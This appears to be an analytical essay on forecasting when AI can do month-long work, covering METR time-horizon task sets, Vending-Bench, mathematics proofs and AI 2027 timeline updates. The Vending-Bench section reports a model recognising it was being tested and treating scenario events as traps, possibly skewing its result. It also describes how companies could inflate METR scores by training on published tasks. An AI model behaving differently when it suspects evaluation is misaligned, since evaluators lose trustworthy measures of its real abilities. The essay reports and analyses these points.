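The mathematics results are also relevant because proving a famous conjecture might require new concepts. In July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) judged that even AI's most impressive contributions to mathematics had applied known techniques. October's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis seems to fit this pattern. Leech and colleagues note that the paper proves one new tool but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. November's full proof might be different, but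 even Alpöge does not yet understand all of its arguments, so mathematicians may need a while to work out how much of it is new.

If the proof contains a substantial new theory, Byrnes's claim that LLMs can't build new concepts will be much harder to defend. If it instead combines known methods in a very long argument, he could accept it as familiar work on an enormous scale, though it would still be surprising that familiar work could achieve this.

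### Running a small business

Running a shop for a month requires many small decisions whose effects appear later, but few of them are difficult on their own. In spring 2025, Anthropic let an earlier Claude model manage a small shop in its office for about a month. The model found suppliers and answered customers, but it lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

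In Vending-Bench, an AI runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and tries to end with as much money as possible. thezvi reports that Claude Fable 5.2 did poorly in the latest results, which is surprising because newer models do far better at most things. The model placed small orders that earned no bulk discounts, paid 40% more for items, negotiated worse and struggled with memory.

The model had also recognised that it was being tested. According to Andon Labs, which runs Vending-Bench, it suspected that suppliers' collapses, customers' complaints and some of the other businesses were traps. That suspicion would also be a reason to avoid large orders, so some of the poor result may reflect it rather than the model's ability to run a business. The memory problems are harder to explain this way, and they are the kind of weakness Ngo expected to hold AI back on long tasks.

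The same model led a broad index of AI ability and could control a robot it had not trained on. If its Vending-Bench result reflects real business ability, running a vending machine well is harder for AI than proving theorems that mathematicians failed to prove for decades, which no one would have predicted from the length of the tasks.

### Writing at book length

AI can easily produce enough words for a book. By September 2023, so many AI-written books were appearing that Amazon limited authors to self-publishing three a day. Writing a good book takes most people much longer than a month, and AI still seems to struggle with quality.

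thezvi considers AI "remarkably bad" at writing as of November 2026. The journalist Kelsey Piper has tried to get models to write scenes in the style of detective novels from the 1920s and 1930s. Piper gives a model the lead-up to a scene from an obscure book and asks for what comes next. The models write better when asked to predict the scene than when asked to write one, which suggests that some of the problem is a bad habit and not a lack of skill. The researcher Dan Hendrycks, on the other hand, thinks Gemini 4 Neon is great at writing.

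These are opinions about short passages. A model that can't write one good scene will not write a good novel. But a model that can write an excellent scene might still fail at a whole book, which also needs a consistent plot and a reason for readers to continue, so short trials can only show that AI is not ready. Judges also disagree far more about good prose than about proofs, so there may never be a single date when AI can write a good book.

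### The cases compared

| Case | Human time | Status | Date | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mathematics problems on OpenAI's list | Unknown, often years without success | Solutions or progress on 372 of about 4,000 | October 2026 | Good for the successes, but no list of failures |
| 68 difficult Erdős problems | Unknown | 5 solved | September 2026 | Very good, with all attempts counted |
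| Riemann hypothesis | Unknown, unsolved for 167 years | Proved, with an expert steering | November 2026 | Very good for the proof, poor for the number of attempts |
| Rebuilding a game's source code | Years for several volunteers | Done, with human guidance | 2026 | Good for the match, poor for AI's share of the work |
| Eli Tyre's software | 7,000 hours, by an AI's estimate | Done, with 70 hours of direction | November 2026 | Weak |
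| Finishing a long video game | About 30 hours | Done, with special tools | May 2025 | Good, but not a month-long task |
| Passable summary of a book | Days | Done | 2021 to 2024 | Good |
| Summary that beats an expert's month | One month | Unsettled | None | Very weak |
| Planning an event | Several weeks | Small event, with human help | June 2025 | Weak, one old trial |
| Running a small business | A month or more | Poor results | November 2026 | Mixed, mostly simulated |
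| Novel engineering research | One to two months for the lidar | Related successes only | None | Weak |
| Writing a good book | Months or years | Not yet, by most accounts | November 2026 | Weak, short passages and opinions |

The dates of AI's successes are probably earlier than the dates when it can usually do such work, because people announce successes and seldom mention failures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao warned about this bias in January, when a new database showed that AI was succeeding at only 1 to 2% of the Erdős problems people tried. On METR's curve, a system with a 2% success rate needs 6.5 doublings to reach 50%, which would take almost two years at 3.6 months per doubling.

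The number of attempts also differs greatly between fields, which makes the spread look wider than it is. With 4,000 attempts, one would expect a first success when the success rate is about one in 4,000. With ten attempts, one would expect to wait until it is about one in ten. These rates are ten doublings apart on METR's curve. So if AI were equally good at two kinds of work, but people tried one 4,000 times and the other ten times, the first reported successes could be about three years apart. (METR has not tested its curve at such low success rates, so this is only a rough guide.)

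People have tried AI on thousands of mathematics problems because each attempt costs little money and a computer can often check the result. Each attempt at organising a month-long event needs a venue, guests and somebody willing to risk a public failure. An AI that could organise a good conference one time in ten would have an 81% chance of failing on both of its first two attempts, and most organisers would probably not let it try again after that.

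## How the choice of test tasks changes the forecast date

Forecasters mostly extrapolate from shorter tasks because so few people have let AI run a month-long project. The date they get depends on which shorter tasks they use. In January 2026, METR replaced its original 170 test tasks (Time Horizon 1, or TH1) with a set of 228 (TH1.1) and measured 14 AI systems again, so anyone can make the same forecast with each set.

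### One model, two sets of tasks

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the description or human completion time of another 53. The removed and altered tasks were mostly confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, rose from 289 minutes to 320. The doubling time of models' horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

A month of work is 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. The number of doublings still needed is log₂(10,020/289) on the old set and log₂(10,020/320) on the new one. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the time from the release of Opus 4.5 to the forecast date.

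| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings to a one-month 50% horizon | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Wait at 50% success | 846 days | 650 days |
| Date at 50% success | March 2028 | September 2027 |
| Wait at 80% success | 1,228 days | 952 days |
| Date at 80% success | April 2029 | July 2028 |

Changing the test tasks moved the forecast date for 50% success six and a half months earlier, although the AI was the same. Only about 24 days of that come from the longer horizon for Opus 4.5. The rest comes from a shorter doubling time, because the new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

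The 80% rows assume METR's average length slope of 0.6, which adds 2.3 doublings. Those doublings take longer on the old task set, so the gap between the two forecasts widens to nine months.

A real 80% horizon may not keep pace as closely. METR explained in a January note on the limits of its method that an AI's 80% horizon can get shorter when the AI improves at tasks it rarely completes, because the extra successes flatten the fitted curve. An improvement in the AI could therefore lead a forecaster using the stricter standard to predict a later date.

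The starting year of the trend matters more than the set of tasks. With the doubling time since 2019, both sets give a date in the summer of 2028. With the doubling time since 2024, the old set gives June 2027 and the new one February 2027. Either choice is defensible, since the longer period has more data and the shorter one better reflects how companies now train AI. The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues later measured on harder tasks would give May 2027.

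The January note still supports the original paper's straight-line extrapolation, which put a one-month horizon in 2030. If the horizon doubled every 196 days and reached one month at the start of 2030, it would have been only 50 minutes when Opus 4.5 came out. Opus 4.5's horizon was more than six times that, so extrapolating from the newest model gives a much earlier date than the old line does.

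### Few long tasks and few measured times

The new set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had measured human times for only five of them, compared with six in the old set, and estimated the other 26. These tasks are the closest to a month of work, and mistakes in their lengths affect the forecast twice.

Suppose METR overestimated the length of its long tasks enough to double the measured horizon of Opus 4.5, so that its true horizon was 160 minutes instead of 320. GPT-4's horizon would hardly change, because GPT-4 almost never completed long tasks. The true doubling time between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 would then be 179 days instead of 151. The forecast date for a one-month horizon would be about ten months later, because the horizon would start lower and grow more slowly. If METR had instead overestimated the length of *every* task by a factor of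 two, the doubling time wouldn't change, and the date would be only one doubling, or five months, later.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis in November 2026 suggests that most errors in human times are of the less harmful kind, which affect the horizons more than the doubling time. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the TH1.1 pace. Counting people's failed attempts would make the forecast date seven to ten weeks earlier.

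The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. If METR did, those tasks would look too short, so recent models' estimated horizons would be too short and their estimated growth too slow. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

The small number of tasks is a separate problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range that contained only 14 of the original tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. There were only six tasks lasting two to four hours, but the model failed all of them, which pulled the whole curve down. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and Anthropic may have avoided teaching the model cybersecurity skills for safety reasons.

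One commenter noted that Opus 4.5 had roughly twice the horizon of GPT-5, although it scored about 75% on the test and GPT-5 about 70%. That is a difference of eight or nine of the 170 tasks. So each extra task that a new model solves brings the forecast date forward by almost three weeks, and a company that trained its model on a few cybersecurity contests could bring it forward by a couple of months. A company could do this on purpose, because METR had published a description of every task, or by accident, if it was training on similar work for other reasons.

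The post also suggested that METR's logistic curve might produce the steady doubling almost automatically. A METR employee replied that quite different curves give the same trend, because the tasks' lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and raw scores have risen at a steady rate. Another reader had estimated the horizons without assuming any particular curve, and found a similar trend with wider margins of error. The post's author accepted that the curve probably didn't matter but still thought the choice of topics did. The concern about topics seems right, because steady progress on tasks that companies train for is weak evidence of when AI will be able to organise conferences.

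### Public answers and tasks within reach

Witkin found further problems with the original set. He could identify 35 of the 46 task families in METR's largest group of tasks. Eleven had solutions on the internet, and the tasks in another ten were public. METR also had only about three successful human attempts per task, from people it had found mostly through its employees' professional network. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, though it also paid bonuses for speed.

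The public answers probably distort a forecast date more than the human times do, although Witkin considers the human times a much bigger problem. If hourly pay made everyone twice as slow, the date would be off by one doubling time. But if each new model has memorised more of the answers than the one before, the estimated doubling time is wrong, and the error in the date grows with every month of extrapolation.

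Kwa and colleagues checked their trend against other benchmarks, and METR's comparison of nine benchmarks found similar growth in several fields. Witkin replied on Transformer that these benchmarks don't provide independent support for the trend, because many of them also use unrealistic tasks and guesses of how long humans take to do them, and AI companies train heavily for all of the benchmarks.

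METR's January note explains that METR, like most benchmark makers, mostly writes tasks that AI can't do yet but might be able to do in one or two years. This is sensible, since a test that every model fails for ten years is not much use. But as a result, the long tasks in a test are the ones that seemed within reach. If somebody builds a set of month-long tasks in 2027 by the same method, it will probably include program rewrites and leave out most of the work that AI will master last. AI would then master the tasks in that set over a shorter period than month-long tasks in general.

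### Whether each doubling gets easier

The forecasts so far assume that every doubling takes the same time. METR acknowledges in its January note that there is a good argument for expecting the doublings to speed up eventually. An AI that could do all the work people can do would have no task length at which it failed half the time, so its horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible within a finite time, the horizon must at some point grow faster.

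The argument partly assumes what it sets out to prove. Steady doubling might instead mean that AI is not on course to match people at everything. Or a superhuman AI might still have a finite horizon, perhaps thousands of years, on some set of well-specified tasks.

A more practical argument is that going from one hour of work to ten requires more new skill than going from one week to ten weeks. Employers seem to believe this about people, since they hire someone for years after a trial of a week or less. But AI already passes many work trials for jobs it can't do, so employers can infer less from an AI's good week than from a person's.

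The table shows the size of the effect, starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes and a first doubling of 131 days. Each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same time, or 10% more. The last column uses a horizon of 34,000 hours, at which AI can do 99% of month-long tasks according to METR's curve.

| Time for each doubling | AI can do half of month-long tasks | AI can do 99% of them |
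|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| The same | September 2027 | June 2030 |
| 10% more than the last | January 2028 | April 2034 |

The assumption changes the date for half of the tasks by only eight months, but the date for nearly all of them by almost six years. So someone who expects each doubling to be easier than the last should also expect month-long tasks to arrive closer together. (If every doubling really took 10% less time, the horizon would become infinite in June 2029, since the remaining doublings would add up to a finite time.)

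According to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable growth curves fit the TH1.1 results about equally well but give very different forecasts. The January note gives an example from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. In the group's model, changing only the setting for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last can move the date at which AI can replace a company's programmers from 2028 to 2050.

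Changing what the horizon measures can also produce much faster growth. People fail more often on longer tasks too, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual 50% horizon over the same period. The faster trend suggests human-level horizons in about 2026 or 2027. This measure is closer to Ngo's idea of comparing AI with experts. But some of METR's contractors gave up because an easier task paid better, and counting those failures makes people look less reliable on long tasks than they are.

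### The 2023 forecasts

Ngo and Kokotajlo made forecasts before METR had a time horizon to extrapolate. In 2023, Ngo guessed that the *t* in t-AGI would grow tenfold every 18 months. Kokotajlo listed the task lengths this implied and put his own guess beside them. He explained that each length stood for AI that could do "pretty much all relevant intellectual tasks" of that length or shorter.

| Year | At Ngo's rate | Kokotajlo's guess |
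|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| 2024 | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2025 | 25 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 2026 | 100 seconds | 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) |
| 2027 | 500 seconds | no limit |
| 2031 | 250,000 seconds (69 hours) | |
| 2032 | 1,000,000 seconds (278 hours) | |

At Ngo's rate, AI would be able to do month-long tasks at about the start of 2032. He called the rate very rough and said someone could probably persuade him to halve or double the 18 months. That gives a range from autumn 2027 to 2040, and Kokotajlo's date falls just outside it.

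By METR's tests, both men's forecasts in the table were far too low. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 19,200 seconds at the end of 2025, which is 768 times Ngo's figure for that year and 192 times Kokotajlo's. On computer use, however, Ngo's 100 seconds for 2026 looks about right, because by June of that year the best models could do about 85% of OSWorld's jobs, which typically take two minutes. The models were well short of Kokotajlo's 33 minutes, since the two strongest fully completed only 20 to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 jobs under 45 minutes.

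The computer-use score is closer to what Ngo and Kokotajlo meant. An AI can't do "pretty much all" tasks of a given length if it fails at most of those that involve a website, however good it is at programming. By that standard, Ngo's numbers were close in mid-2026 and Kokotajlo's were too high. Newer models have surely done better since June, so Kokotajlo's guess for the whole of 2026 may have missed by less.

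Ngo also listed things he thought AI would more likely than not be able to do by the end of 2025, and others at which the best humans would still be better. Some were about chatbot relationships or how AI systems behave in groups. The ones about work, as far as one can score them, came out like this:

| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps, except the most complex | Mostly right |
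| AI beats anyone at any computer task an office worker can do in ten minutes | Wrong |
| AI writes award-winning stories and publishable 50,000-word books | Wrong by most accounts |
| AI makes coherent five-minute films | Mostly wrong, since people still had to join short clips |
| AI does better than most peer reviewers | Unclear, with no agreed test |
| AI writes better real-world plans than any human, averaged over many fields | Unclear, with no agreed test |
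| People are still better at writing novels | Right |
| People are still better at robustly following a plan for several days | Right |
| People are still better at scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems | Right, but not for long |
| People are still better at typical manual work | Right |

Developing an app is a one-day task on Ngo's scale. AI could do it before it had mastered ten-minute computer tasks, but the shorter tasks should have come first if length is what matters most. The table also includes three ordinary office skills that AI lacked or that nobody could score, so people can easily disagree about whether AI can do "most cognitive tasks".

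Ngo's predictions about what people would still do better than AI at the end of 2025 were all correct, but AI has since progressed unevenly on those tasks. Ten months later, it was producing hundreds of new theorems but still couldn't write a good novel or do most manual work. Kokotajlo had replied to Ngo in 2023 that whatever AI couldn't do by the end of 2025, it would be able to do by the end of 2027, except perhaps manual work. For that forecast to hold, AI must write a good novel within about a year.

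### AI 2027 and its updates

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI that is good at programming speeds up AI research. In one co-author's summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Naam, who compares such forecasts with company records, says that in the scenario AI can by about now do software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 can do tasks that take them more than a year.

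As in Kokotajlo's 2023 argument about half-hour tasks, AI then masters tasks of nearly every length in quick succession. It masters programming first, then research, and then uses its research to master everything else. AI can plan a conference soon after it can rewrite a program because a much better AI has been developed in between, and the lengths of the two jobs matter little.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's earlier model had, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) then moved the dates earlier. It forecast the arrival of an *Automated Coder*, meaning AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median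 date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, citing the switch from TH1 to TH1.1 and results from newer models. He also lowered the 80% horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that second change alone makes the forecast date more than six months earlier.

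METR's choice of tasks moved the date of a prominent forecast, though other changes happened at the same time. The forecast also depended on each doubling of the time horizon taking less time than the last. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of between 1 and 2.5 hours, depending on the method. With a steady doubling every four months from that starting point, the horizon would not have reached a working year until 2029.

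The group's latest forecast depends much less on time horizons. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a *Superhuman AI Researcher* at some point in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. That is roughly when a company would rather have AI researchers and no humans than the best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

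They reached these dates by extrapolating several other measures:

- "Research taste", or how well AI chooses what to try, gives July or September 2027.
- The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Anthropic employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up give mid-2028.
- The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the recent acceleration, gives February 2027.

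The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most rely on data from one company. The biggest single influence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of that speedup by November had been less than 4%.

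Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the assessment "is missing too much". Cotra, who is much more worried, also wants far more concrete evidence.

### What AI researchers expect of separate tasks

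Most of these forecasters give one date for a whole class of work. A survey that asks about tasks one at a time shows more directly how far apart in time experts expect AI to master them. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. For each of 39 tasks, respondents estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do it (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

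For 33 of the tasks, that date was within ten years. The other six were further off. The table shows five of those six and, for comparison, a website that was among the 33:

| Task | Date of a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | by 2028 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper from the paper alone | about 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | about 2040 |
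| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | about 2042 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | about 2045 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2050 |

These dates span at least 22 years. The tasks differ in length, but the website, the replication and the machine-learning paper could each take a skilled person between a few weeks and a few months. The dates for these three span about 14 years, so AI researchers in 2023 did not expect AI to master all work of that length at about the same time, even within computing.

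The researchers were also badly wrong about mathematics, which is a reason not to rely on the exact gaps in their forecasts. They expected AI to wire a house ten years before it solved a famous open problem. Electricians still wire houses, but OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with Alpöge steering, some 24 years ahead of the forecast. The spread was wide, as the researchers expected, but the tasks came in a different order. They probably ranked the tasks by how hard people find them.

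The wording of the question mattered even more than the task. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and their answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked others about the full automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that is better and cheaper at every task should be able to do every occupation. Both groups came from the same population, so a disagreement about AI progress can't explain the 69-year difference. People seem to imagine different work when they read "task" and "occupation", possibly a short exercise for the first and years of responsibility for the second. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before.

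### Different tasks or a different pace

The forecasts look less contradictory next to the work each one refers to.

| Forecast | Made in | Work that AI must be able to do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from TH1.1 | January 2026 | Half of month-long tasks like METR's | September 2027 |
| Ngo's rate | 2023 | Nearly all month-long intellectual tasks | about 2032 |
| Kokotajlo's guess | 2023 | Nearly all intellectual tasks of any length | 2027 |
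| Anthropic | March 2025 | Match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | late 2026 or early 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Replace an AI company's software engineers | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Replace an AI company's researchers | 2027 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Every task | 2047 |

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sceptically examines Anthropic's forecast, which is ambiguous because it refers to "most" disciplines. AI has arguably reached the forecast level in mathematics, but a forecaster would also need to decide how many other disciplines count and whether a biologist's laboratory work is part of the job.

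Disagreements about pace are clearest between people who use the same definition. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for the Automated Coder were two years apart, though they used the same model and mostly the same data. Lifland and colleagues think 2027 is likely for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. At least within this circle, people who follow AI closely and agree on what they are forecasting now mostly differ by only a year or two.

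Other disputes are largely about which work counts. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus accepted the measurement for the sake of argument, but objected that it covered only software, at a 50% success rate. He said it didn't show that the model could do most things a person can do in 16 hours, such as watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. METR would agree that the horizon doesn't cover that. Marcus and the people he was criticising could have expected the same scores on METR's next test and still disagreed about whether to panic.

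If Lifland and colleagues are right, the choice of test tasks may soon matter less. In METR's comparison, computer use was about two years behind software at the recent pace of progress. If AI progress were five times as fast, the lag would be about five months, and AI could learn to organise the conference in the same year as it learned to do the rewrite.

But this forecast depends on test tasks too. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic comes from scores on well-specified tests, according to Mother Jones. AI research may speed up progress much more on work that a computer can score than on work that takes months to judge, because researchers need results to learn from. In that case, an AI that can replace Anthropic's researchers could arrive in 2027, years before one that can run a good conference.
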